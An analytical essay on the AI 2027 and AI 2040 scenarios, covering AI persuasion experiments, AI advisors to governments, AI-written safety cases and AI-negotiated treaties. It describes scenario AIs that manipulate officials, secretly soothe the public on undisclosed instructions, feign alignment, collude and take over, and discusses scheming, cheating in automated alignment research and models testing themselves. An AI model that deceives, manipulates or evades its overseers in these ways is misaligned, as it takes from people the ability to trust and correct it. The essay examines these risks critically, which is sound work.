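In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins over many officials through ordinary office politics and lobbying, which it does better and faster than people can, and by giving excellent advice. According to an appendix, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill and charisma of a typical corporate lobbyist. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence might be able to convince anyone of anything, but it deliberately left that ability out of the scenario.

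This is convincing for November, when the committee wants to continue anyway, but less convincing for 2028. An ordinary lobbyist doesn't usually charm opponents out of their suspicions, or persuade the commanders of two rival militaries to hand over their weapons. By then the story seems to rely on unusual persuasive ability, or on a record of good advice so long that nobody wants to argue with it.

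The largest experiments so far test the first of these. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the average version of the AI moved people's views by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

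In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI's persuasiveness with that of members of the public, elite debaters and professional canvassers, across four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours researching them and could win £1,000. After eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

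A difference of four or five points can decide a close vote. Among people who initially disagreed, 48% ended up agreeing with the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Reversing the 6–4 vote in the slowdown ending would require converting at least two of the six members who voted to slow down. If each conversion is independent, the AI's rate gives an 87% chance of success, and the human rates give 44–66%. Officials who have thought hard about a question should be harder to convert than survey participants, so the real chances would be lower for both the AI and human persuaders.

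The AI won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Participants who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

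If this carries over to government, an office could protect itself with fairly little effort by accepting AI advice only as short memos and having staff check the claims. The officials in *AI 2027* instead talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. But a short memo wouldn't help if the evidence behind it was already false.

Opinions also matter less than what officials do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in total. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Agent-5's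 task in November is more like getting supporters to sign than winning a debate, because most of the committee already wants to race and only needs encouragement.

There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a cabinet:

- The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and signing a petition or donating part of a £1 bonus costs very little. Officials have staff, rivals and reputations to protect.
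- Knowledge helps, but only somewhat. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones.
- The effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Agent-5 speaks to its officials every day, however, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations keep the effect alive.
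- The last conversations took place in May 2026, and newer models may be better at this.

The experiments make Agent-5's eloquence more plausible, but the story depends more on its months of useful advice and its control over the evidence, which the experiments don't test.

### An AI on the official's side

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the attacker's tools in *AI 2027* improve enormously while everybody else's stay roughly the same. In the scenario, AI cures cancer and even aging by 2029, so Buterin argues that people should also have much better defenses against disease, hacking and manipulation. Against a persuasive superintelligence, he wants people to have their own AI that runs locally, is loyal to them and is only slightly less capable, so that they don't have to judge the superintelligence's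 arguments alone.

Buterin admits that giving such an AI to everyone by 2027 would be very difficult. But if a few politicians, civil servants and programmers make all the important decisions, giving it to them might be enough. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

Kokotajlo (2025) gives the best reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, arguing that nobody in the race ending could supply a trustworthy AI analyst. No rival has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as OpenBrain's. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, because DeepCent raced just as hard, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyst anyway. A smaller company might learn to build a loyal AI in 2028, but by then Agent-5 could be using regulation to undermine it.

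The reply assumes that OpenBrain is far ahead and that everyone's AIs are misaligned. The AI Futures Project dropped the first assumption in its later story about competing AIs, because several real companies seemed close to the lead at the start of 2026. In that story, a shutdown order follows tests by rival AIs but comes too late to contain Agent-4, so independent advice only partly succeeds. Kokotajlo had said that he would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of each other, but that making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months.

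The second assumption is harder to dismiss. Suppose each of two advisors has a 30% chance of being misaligned. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are misaligned is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If both companies use the same flawed training method, so that their AIs fail together, that chance is 30%. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that even thousands of companies would train their AIs on similar data with similar methods. Advice from a second company is therefore less of a safeguard than it looks, and officials would do better to choose advisors that were trained differently.

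Two misaligned advisors might also work together, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Tom Davidson of Forethought asks why they would side with each other over humans, since humans could reward a single defector for exposing the rest. Lukas Finnveden, also of Forethought, favors offering such deals but doubts that humans would promise enough, or could still judge which AI was telling the truth once the AIs were much smarter. Even so, when two AIs disagree, an official learns that at least one of them is wrong, a warning that officials who can consult only Agent-5 never get.

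Davidson also suggests a check that needs no second AI. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the fifty best ways to defend humanity, ask human experts for their own fifty, and treat a glaring omission from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo expects people would argue endlessly about whether an omission was sinister or just a difference of opinion. When Finnveden replied that a united company would have real power over its AIs, Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5, but in the story the company's leaders trust it.

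Officials can benefit from a second opinion only if they see it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a small experiment where 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks with advice from one or two AIs. When they saw two AI recommendations, they gave weight to both and about a third of the weight to their own first guess. But when consulting the second AI took an extra step, only some of them tried, and not everyone who tried got an answer. A government that wanted independent advice to influence decisions could show officials both recommendations every time.

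## Officials advised by an aligned superhuman AI

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American president gets honest advice from an AI that is better than human experts at almost everything, then chooses an arms race that could end in nuclear war. The AI, Safer-3, is one of a series of safer systems that OpenBrain uses after shutting down the misaligned Agent-4. From February 2028, it advises the company's chief executive on most decisions and the president on geopolitics.

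### The president's choice

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 run at 75 times human speed, doing as much thinking as 30 million people. They keep reports ready on the 100 questions that leaders are most likely to ask. For anything else, they write a report 100 times faster than the best human analysts, so a 40-hour week of staff work takes 24 minutes and the president can get more good analysis than he has time to read.

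Asked to help chart a path forward, Safer-3 describes three strategies towards China:

- **Do nothing.** America holds its AIs back, China doesn't, and China gains an overwhelming lead.
- **Race.** America deploys superintelligence aggressively until it can defeat China in battle or bring it down from within. China might see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one.
- **Make a deal.** Both countries get most of what they want, with less risk of war and more time to manage the transition.

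Safer-3 doesn't recommend an option, though its descriptions make the deal sound best. It still sees some risk of losing control of its successors, which more time would reduce. The president consults his human advisors and the Oversight Committee and decides to race.

Two leaders could accept everything Safer-3 tells them and still disagree about whether to race or make a deal. *AI 2027* gives no odds of war, so this example assumes that racing has a 10% chance of causing a war and otherwise ends in outright victory. A leader who values victory at 100, a deal at 70 and a war at 0 would race, because racing has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. A leader who values a war at −500 but agrees about victory and the deal would choose the deal, because the expected value of racing falls to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Safer-3 can improve the 10% estimate and describe what a war would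 be like, but it can't work out from the evidence how bad a leader ought to consider one.

The president's decision also depends on predictions, not just values. He hopes that China won't fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war goes nuclear. Safer-3 could have estimated how likely each outcome was, but the story doesn't show him asking it to.

The short list may also have weakened the case for a deal. In December, diplomats had discussed stopping AI development outright, merging the two countries' research, and creating an international inspectorate. Safer-3 puts all of these under one heading, so a president who dislikes one can easily dismiss them all. The deal the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040* is much closer to the option the president rejects than to the one he picks.

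In March the committee members discuss their goals with Safer-3 more directly. They consider whether they could rewrite the AIs' Spec to balance everyone's interests equally, whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself. Safer-3 can explain the consequences of each answer, but the members mostly avoid answering because they have more pressing work. Until they decide, the AIs keep following the existing Spec, which leaves the committee in charge.

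### Whose advisor it is

In the AI Futures Project's summary, the superintelligence is aligned with the Oversight Committee and gives it extremely good advice "to further their own goals." The public benefits because the committee happens to use its power fairly well. A footnote applies C. S. Lewis's word "Conditioners", for people able to shape all later generations as they please, both to the committee and to the Agent-4 collective and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending.

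Much of the advisor's work is popular. During the 2028 campaign, it writes speeches and advises both sides on policy under the committee's access rules. By October, copies of its successor, Safer-4, are managing job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced, and the politicians it advises are unusually generous to the unemployed. Other copies work at the Food and Drug Administration, where new treatments move through approval faster than ever before.

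The race ending describes Agent-5's handling of job losses in almost the same words as the slowdown ending, but in the race ending the AIs later kill everyone. A cabinet secretary who looked only at jobs, incomes and growth couldn't tell whether the AI advising him was aligned.

In May, the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve how people feel about AI. Two months earlier, most people wanted AI development to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating was about −20%. The AI could change these opinions without lying. For example, if someone asked about layoffs, it could begin with the promised basic income and briefly mention the forecasts of further layoffs at the end.

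The AI calms the public out of obedience, not misalignment, and this weakens one of the few outside checks on the committee. Public pressure helped produce the October 2027 vote to slow down. If the committee made a similar mistake in 2028, its own AI would already have been calming the public. By 2029, people have superintelligent advisors on their phones that try to answer honestly "except on certain topics", and the AI's skill at public relations smooths over much of the remaining dissent.

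An AI that served the public directly would also have problems, because people disagree and somebody would have to decide what the public wanted. And if an AI overruled an elected president based on its own reading of the public interest, officials would struggle to tell it from a misaligned one. An appendix to *AI 2027* suggests the more modest safeguard of publishing the principles by which AIs choose what advice to give. If those principles prohibited secretly influencing users, the AI could follow the committee's orders on most subjects and still refuse the May instructions.

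### A safety case that AIs wrote

*AI 2027* tells readers that Safer-4 is aligned, but the officials in the story have only a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

Humans can read Safer-2's reasoning but need its help to check Safer-3's. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, which arrives in April 2028 and soon has almost a million copies doing research at 40 times human speed. The AIs write most of Safer-4's safety case and most of the tests. The safety team can find nothing wrong with either, but its members disagree about whether the AIs are aligned, and some beg for more time. But the AIs would do 40 weeks of thinking during each week of human review, and DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain carries on.

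The plan is to repeat this indefinitely, with each AI overseeing the next. If every handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten in a row have about a 60% chance of succeeding (0.95¹⁰). But aligned AIs might get better at aligning their successors. If the risk of failure starts at 5% and halves with each handover, the chance that they all succeed stays at about 90% however long the chain becomes. A lot therefore depends on whether alignment research improves faster than the systems become harder to align.

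In the MIRI critique, Harms thinks the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and objects to how OpenBrain develops the safer systems. The team tries many training methods, reads the resulting AIs' written thoughts and keeps the methods that seem to work. This selects for AIs with good goals, but also for AIs whose bad goals don't show in their thoughts, so the thoughts become less reliable as evidence the harder the team selects.

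*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIs doing research could also mislead people unintentionally, even if none of them is scheming. Developers train AIs to produce research that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Other AI mistakes may be so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. Later experiments would usually expose such errors, but with a superintelligence, the first clear sign of a mistake might be a catastrophe.

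Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, also warn about adding up evidence that isn't independent. Imagine an official who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an AI is scheming, then receives ten reassuring papers. If the papers are independent and each halves the odds, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how AIs work, and there is a 20% chance that the assumption is wrong and the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then

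0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 10%,

about a hundred times higher, even though no single paper contains an obvious error.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also provides encouraging evidence. AI models acting as researchers tried to fix known alignment problems in other models. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored nearly as well on an alignment test as the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Directions suggested by humans didn't improve the results. A monitor flagged possible cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, and none of the confirmed attempts ended up as a reported method.

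Those AIs had a score to improve, and the paper lists the lack of a benchmark as one way the approach could fail. Safer-2's developers have something like a score because they can compare its readable thoughts with the Spec. The warnings from Bowkis and colleagues apply most strongly to Safer-4, because the AIs write most of the tests for it as well as most of the answers.

### What officials could check

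Officials couldn't repeat the AIs' research, but they could check more than the story shows them checking.

| Question | What officials could do | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts right? | Have staff trace a sample of claims to their sources | That the advisor left out nothing important |
| Are the forecasts good? | Record them and compare them with events | Forecasts of unique events, such as a war with China |
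| Is the advice slanted? | Put the same question to isolated copies and older models | That they don't all share the same slant |
| Do the policies work? | Measure jobs, incomes and patients' health | That the AI will behave the same way once it has more power |
| Is the advisor aligned? | Pay outside researchers to attack the safety case | That a superintelligence couldn't fool the tests |

Forecasts are the easiest kind of advice to check. If Safer-3 gives 200 events a 90% chance each, about 180 should happen. If the events are unrelated and only 160 happen, bad luck is very unlikely to be the reason. But even a perfect record wouldn't show that Safer-3 is aligned, because a misaligned superintelligence could also predict events.

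Human specialists can also test some of the advisor's more dramatic claims. When researchers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers a plan to make and release mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. *AI 2027* adds that this would probably destroy the biosphere. Harms thinks that is overblown, though mirror organisms could still do catastrophic damage. A president could ask biologists to examine the plan before it influences policy.

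The last row of the table is the hardest. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed circumstances that would undermine its argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was safe. One was AI doing nearly all the important work in a critical area of safety research without human experts routinely reviewing it closely enough to spot serious problems. OpenBrain has probably reached that point by April 2028. Anthropic also considered whether a model might distort the information reaching government decision-makers. It thought this unlikely, but noted that it could see little of how governments used its models, which made realistic testing harder. Keeping a president's conversations with an AI secret from foreign spies would also hide them from the people best able to notice that something was wrong.

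Developers already use AI models to help test those same models. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* (2026) points out that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it, and that the company acknowledged the risk.

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that the developer missed or played down. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had seen some of Anthropic's unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* concluded that this section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report included a review by Claude, but the trust that could have requested an outside review hadn't done so. Claude's review did criticize the report, so an AI reviewer can be useful, but a review by the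 same AI is a poor way to find a hidden flaw in that AI.

Officials could insist that human reviewers get access to the models and enough time to examine them. In the story, the race with China leaves too little time for this, so the president's decision in February makes the safety case harder to check in April.

### Whether to ask how people should live

By 2029 in *AI 2027*, AIs and robots are on course to do almost all the work, and people worry that humanity will become a society of consumers living on a basic income and AI entertainment. Some want to ask the latest system, Safer-∞, what to do instead. Others object that it could persuade people of its own vision so easily that an AI would in effect be deciding humanity's future. But the scenario also raises the question of what use a superintelligence is if people won't take its advice on their most important problems.

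The objection applies even if the AI never lies. On a question as broad as how to live, there are good arguments for many answers, and an advisor has to choose which arguments to present and in what order. If Safer-∞ could persuade people of any of those answers, their agreement would be no evidence that its answer was good. With a less persuasive AI, people could learn something from listening and then disagreeing.

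Safer-∞'s vision might also be largely the committee's, since the AI is aligned with the committee, but it may go further than the members have. In July 2028, Safer-4 tells China's AI that its American masters are not yet ambitious enough to realize their destiny, and that one day it will help them fill the universe with colonies. An advisor this sure of what its clients will eventually want could influence their goals while loyally following their orders.

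The AI already runs much of the government and manages public opinion, so people who refused to consult it would still be under its influence. The government mostly lets people find their own way. Many choose consumerism, while others turn to religion or reject consumer culture. People can still ask the advisors on their phones about their own lives.

Asking Safer-∞ about the consequences of a decision would be safer than asking it what to decide. Citizens could first debate what they want, then ask about each proposal's downsides and who would be worse off, and have separate copies of the AI argue for the alternatives. The AI could still slant its answers, but people could compare their earlier and later views and ask what had changed their minds.

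The government, rather than individuals, has to decide who owns resources in space, what rights digital minds have, and whether people may use AI to convert their neighbors or to make sure their children never lose their faith. If officials consult Safer-∞ on that last question, they will be getting advice from a very persuasive AI on how much AI persuasion to allow.

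## AI forecasters and advisors for a whole society in AI 2040

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee and a president get the best AI advice, while the public gets a version of the AI with undisclosed instructions. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, voters, politicians and journalists also have AI advisors, and much of the scenario's politics depends on them.

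By the mid-2030s in that scenario, AIs as capable as top human experts can solve many technical problems. Governments still have to pass laws about who gets the new wealth and how fast robots may multiply, and real legislatures often fail at easier tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the plan, Scott Alexander asks what would supply the political will. The authors' "excuse", as Alexander calls it, is AI superforecasters and similar tools. (Human superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events.)

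### From a good record to a new law

The idea belongs to a field called AI for epistemics, which means using AI to help people find out what is true. *AI 2040* has a supplement about it. The reasoning, as Alexander summarizes it, has roughly four steps:

1. Today's forecasting tools improve and build up a record of accurate predictions.
2. People come to trust them, and the tools grow into a wide range of advisors that voters, politicians and the media use to picture the future.
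3. The advisors argue convincingly that a policy will go well and that the alternative is mass poverty, rule by a few tech owners or, in some cases, doomsday.
4. Voters demand the policy, and politicians who would normally block it let it through.

In AI 2040, every American adult receives a citizen's dividend, funded by fees for permits to own robots and computing power. According to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers (Hamamoto, 2026), the scenario's dividend is $45,000 per person in 2032 and rises to about $1 million by 2035. A voter in 2031 would have to believe that the economy was about to grow by 50% in a single year, when 3% is normal. An AI that had correctly predicted the strange events of 2029 and 2030 could make such growth easier to believe.

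The AI advisors arrive too late to explain the scenario's most important decision, America's 2029 offer of a deal to China. According to Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a blog review that largely endorses the plan, public pressure on companies to train "truthseeking AIs" comes in 2033 and reliable AI lie detectors come in 2037. Earlier forecasting tools might help the president in 2029, but the scenario mostly assumes the president's good judgment. Their advice can explain how America keeps making good decisions in the decade after the deal.

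Thomas Larsen, who led the work on *AI 2040*, says in *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) that the team is especially uncertain about how America would govern itself, because the question is social and political and further from their expertise.

### Where the idea came from

Forethought's *Project ideas* (January 2024), by Lukas Finnveden, credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of its ideas. Finnveden's favorite projects included an organization that would start using AI to investigate important questions, and laws against harmful AI persuasion.

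Shulman made the case at length later in 2024 on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that officials can do more or less as they like on most big policy questions, because there is no agreed way to tell a reasonable judgment from an irresponsible one. If tests showed that certain AIs had better judgment than any human, and everyone could see their answers, an official who ignored them would look less like someone who had made an honest mistake and more like someone who had falsified the accounts. As an example, he said such advisors might have made the Covid pandemic much less damaging.

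This mechanism requires less of the public than the four steps do. Most voters wouldn't need to follow the argument for a policy, as long as journalists and rival politicians could point to the advice a minister had ignored. But both sides would have to accept the same advisors as reliable. If each party had its own, a minister could always find one that agreed.

Finnveden returned to the subject in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, also from 2024, which separates two kinds of work. One is making AIs better at finding the truth, ideally faster than they improve at other things. The other is getting people to trust AI's findings the right amount, since they could easily trust them too much or too little. An independent organization that rated the truthfulness of popular AIs would help with this.

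A later article, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, argues that the first kind of work will stop being the hard part, because as AI takes over research and development, anyone willing to spend enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. That also makes it easy for a company or party to build a persuasive advisor that isn't truthful. A reader of Larsen's post similarly concludes that many of the tools already exist and just need more users, while others need lobbying, for instance to get AI fact-checks into the media. Apart from work that is really alignment research, the reader's one exception is a lie detector for humans.

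### How well AI forecasts now

The first step of the plan is already well advanced. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems are scored on how accurately they predict events. In 2025, an AI system finished in the top ten.

Metaculus also compares professional forecasters with bots. The professionals clearly led in the rounds up to mid-2025, but AI forecasters have improved since then.

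*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report by Rohan Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes one such system. AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts of the same event. A supervising agent reconciles the forecasts, and a statistical step then corrects the typical biases of language models. The system matched human superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of questions. On a harder set taken from busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, it did worse than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price gave better results than the price alone. This supports having many advisors, because even a weaker one can improve the combined forecast if it adds information that the others lack.

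### Why a treaty is harder to forecast

Contest questions usually have clear answers within weeks or months. A president considering a treaty to slow AI wants to know what the world will be like in ten years if America signs it and if it doesn't. For several reasons, an AI that does well on the first kind of question might do badly on the second.

One is the lack of feedback. Suppose one advisor gives the treaty an 80% chance of success and another gives it 50%. If it succeeds, the odds that the first advisor has the better model rise by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. With 20 separate treaties, 16 of which succeeded, the factor would be

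1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47,

which is strong evidence. (The 0.4 is 0.2 / 0.5, for each failure.) But nobody is going to sign 20 treaties on superintelligence. The closest precedents don't narrow things down much either. As Alexander notes, the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

*AI 2040* illustrates the difficulty. Hamamoto reports that five of its writers separately estimated the chance that something like Plan A would happen, and their answers ranged from 3% to 15%, even though they had worked on the same scenario for months and had presumably read the same evidence.

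Another problem is that an accurate forecast can give a misleading impression of what a decision would do. Suppose two rival countries get on well half the time. The chance of war in the next decade is 2% when relations are good and 10% when they are bad, and a treaty changes neither number. Leaders sign a treaty in 80% of the good periods but only 20% of the bad ones. The chance of war is then

- with a treaty: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%
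- without one: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

A forecaster who reported these numbers would be perfectly accurate, but the president might conclude that signing the treaty more than halves the risk of war, when in fact signing has no effect on that risk. To give useful advice, the AI has to work out what the treaty itself would cause, which forecasting contests mostly don't test. Nobody can check the answer directly afterwards, because they can't see what would have happened if America had made the other choice.

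Widely trusted forecasts also affect the events they predict. If the advisors warn of a 60% chance of a financial panic, the government may act and prevent it. The usual scoring rules would then count a valuable warning against the advisors. In a society where everyone consulted them, their most valuable warnings might lower their scores the most.

AI may still judge treaties at least as well as people do. Human experts face the same problems, and an AI could examine far more history and state its assumptions. But its track record would mostly cover other kinds of questions, so the public would need other reasons to trust it on treaties.

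### What would make the advisors trustworthy

*AI 2040* offers three main reasons: the public can see how companies train their AIs, many companies compete, and eventually lie detectors work.

In *AI 2040*, research transparency means that companies publish nearly everything about how they develop frontier AI, including designs, training methods and alignment techniques. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo compares this to the ingredient label on food and argues that people deserve to know exactly what values a company puts into its AIs. If a company trained its advisor to favor a politician, rival companies and outside researchers could notice and raise the alarm.

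This is much better than the situation in *AI 2027*, where a few insiders decide what the public's AI is for. It works best against loyalties that someone deliberately put in an AI. An AI can also become misaligned by accident, and that problem might not be visible even if its developers honestly published everything they did.

The plan also keeps the computers that serve customers private, which makes sense because people tell their advisors personal things. But a company could give its AI extra instructions on these computers after the public training had finished. Undisclosed instructions like those in *AI 2027*, which make the public feel better about AI, might go unnoticed unless a separate rule required companies to publish their instructions.

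Without transparency, people would have to rely on an advisor's forecasting record. A disloyal advisor could build trust by forecasting accurately on small questions, then exploit that trust on an important one.

Because the algorithms are public and progress is slower, companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. A voter who doubts one advisor can ask several others. Kokotajlo warns that if one company dominated, subtle bias in its chatbot could swing elections without anyone detecting it. If 60% of voters consulted the chatbot and it moved 2% of them from one candidate to the other, 1.2% of all voters would switch, changing the margin by 2.4 points.

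Bayesian Investor is about 70% confident that Plan A would lead to many roughly equal AIs. But transparency could still make shared flaws more likely, because every company could read about the best training method, and most would probably use it. In the scenario, different AIs have different goals and values, which should help protect against bias, but less against a mistake in a training method they share.

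A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement disputes that having your own AI protects you from manipulation. The reader argues that AIs would then just try to persuade other AIs, and that nobody knows whether the defenders would have the advantage. The experiments on AI persuasion described earlier don't settle this, because they tested AIs talking to people.

By the scenario's chapter on 2037, titled "The Apocalyptic Arrival of Truth on Earth," lie detectors work on both AIs and humans, including politicians and chief executives. Lie detection would be most useful for forecasts that nobody can score for years, such as one about a treaty, because a forecasting record helps least with these. A reliable detector could show immediately whether the AI believed what it was telling the president.

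A test of whether an AI believes what it says couldn't show that the belief was true. Bayesian Investor worries about AIs that mistakenly think they are aligned with humans. Those AIs would pass the test, and so would an advisor that sincerely misunderstood China.

Even a very good lie detector would cause problems when used on people. Suppose a detector catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. A government uses it while asking 1,000 officials whether they are plotting to seize control of the AIs, and ten of them are. The detector would flag about ten plotters and about ten innocent officials. A flag would justify an investigation, but if the government treated flags as proof, it would ruin about as many innocent officials as plotters.

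One of the scenario's authors, replying to readers, put the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds if AI development pauses at the level of top human experts, and at about 95% with superintelligence, but said that whether Plan A is a good idea doesn't depend on them. Bayesian Investor gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will be reliable in time, but thinks the scenario's hopeful mood depends rather heavily on it. Both views can be right, because the deal begins eight years before the detectors arrive and has to work without them at first. But if they never came, people would have much less reason to believe AI advisors on the questions they can't check for themselves.

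### When people accept the forecast and still disagree

If the advisors were accurate and everyone trusted them, some political disputes would end, because both sides want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. For example, if two parties both want lower unemployment and the advisors predict that one party's plan would raise it, that party has a strong reason to change its plan.

Other disputes would continue. In the scenario, countries limit the growth of robot and computing production to fourfold a year. Bayesian Investor sees some risk that Democrats would demand a strict limit on robots to protect jobs, while Republicans would demand a loose one to create wealth. Even if every advisor agreed that the strict limit would, say, keep five million people in work for three more years and cost the average household $20,000 a year, voters who accepted both numbers could still disagree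 about it. Some could support the limit because they see work as a source of dignity.

The best reply is that there would be enough new wealth for most people to get what they wanted. Alexander considers this the central insight of Plan A. A large enough dividend could compensate people who lost their jobs, and the two neighbors might find a compromise that neither could afford today. Money is less helpful when the dispute is about power, religion, or what values the AIs should have. The scenario's governments have to settle that last question before 2040, when they give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear launch.

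Another reader of the announcement accepts that an American AI safety agency would have good AI assistants, but doubts that they would cure its dysfunction. The reader imagines an agency with 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about a datacenter in the ocean harming fish. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI subtly smarter, and rivals copy it. Two months later, the agency finally warns the president that the technique may be making AIs more deceptive, but the president is busy with a war in the Middle East and has to give a speech about the fish.

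The story is a caricature, but every official in it has enough information to see that something is wrong. They lack time and a shared sense of what matters most. AI advisors could save time by drafting the warning in an hour. Shulman's mechanism might help officials agree on priorities, if ignoring a public forecast of danger became embarrassing enough to push the fish down the agenda.

Elections could also favor a simple policy over the one with the best forecast. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader argues that if AI became the biggest issue in a campaign, the candidate with the simplest solution would win, and that "take over the AI companies" is simpler than a treaty with China. An advisor could explain to voters why the treaty would be better. But a comment on the LessWrong post *AI for Epistemics* describes good results as roughly the product of how much people try to understand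 and how able they are to do so. AI mainly improves the ability, so a better advisor makes little difference to somebody who doesn't want to know.

Some people might even use their advisors to avoid changing their minds. In the same discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader asks what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to a religion or cause. One person could do this sincerely, and others might then copy it to prove their own loyalty. Another participant expects only a small share of people to go that far, but a milder version seems likely. Many people enjoy hearing that they were right, and companies competing for customers have a reason to offer advisors that tell them so. Some customers would buy such an advisor even if an ingredient label disclosed that it was built to flatter them.

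## Treaties negotiated by AIs and treaties checked by people

In *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, a treaty between the United States and China ends the AI race. In both endings of *AI 2027*, AIs design the treaty and a new AI called Consensus-1 enforces it. In *AI 2040*, people negotiate Plan A's central deal, and inspectors check compliance for about ten years before AIs take over the most dangerous decisions.

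In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a real treaty that needs no advanced AI. Their draft would stop AI development before superintelligence exists.

| Treaty | Who drafts it | What inspectors check | What happens if a country cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, 2028 | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | That both countries are replacing their chips | Consensus-1 resists from inside the country's own infrastructure |
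| *AI 2027*, race ending, 2029 | Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart | The same | The same, but Consensus-1 serves the AIs that made it |
| Plan A | Human officials | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Both countries lose their new data centers |
| MIRI draft | Human researchers | Chips, training runs and research | Sanctions, then stronger measures |

### The 2028 treaty

In the slowdown ending, human diplomats fail to reach any agreement in December 2027. The AI Futures Project says the main problem is political. Engineers on both sides have worked on ways to verify a deal, such as sealed devices that report what a chip is computing. But neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced the devices would catch cheating.

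By June 2028 the AIs are steering the talks. Some American delegates get Safer-4's advice through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to DeepCent-2. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The American diplomats say they can prove this if China gives them access to DeepCent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the AI. China suspects a trick and refuses.

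The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own datacenters. China has older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The conversation stalls when the Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has effectively been in charge of security there. China has no test that DeepCent-2 clearly could not influence.

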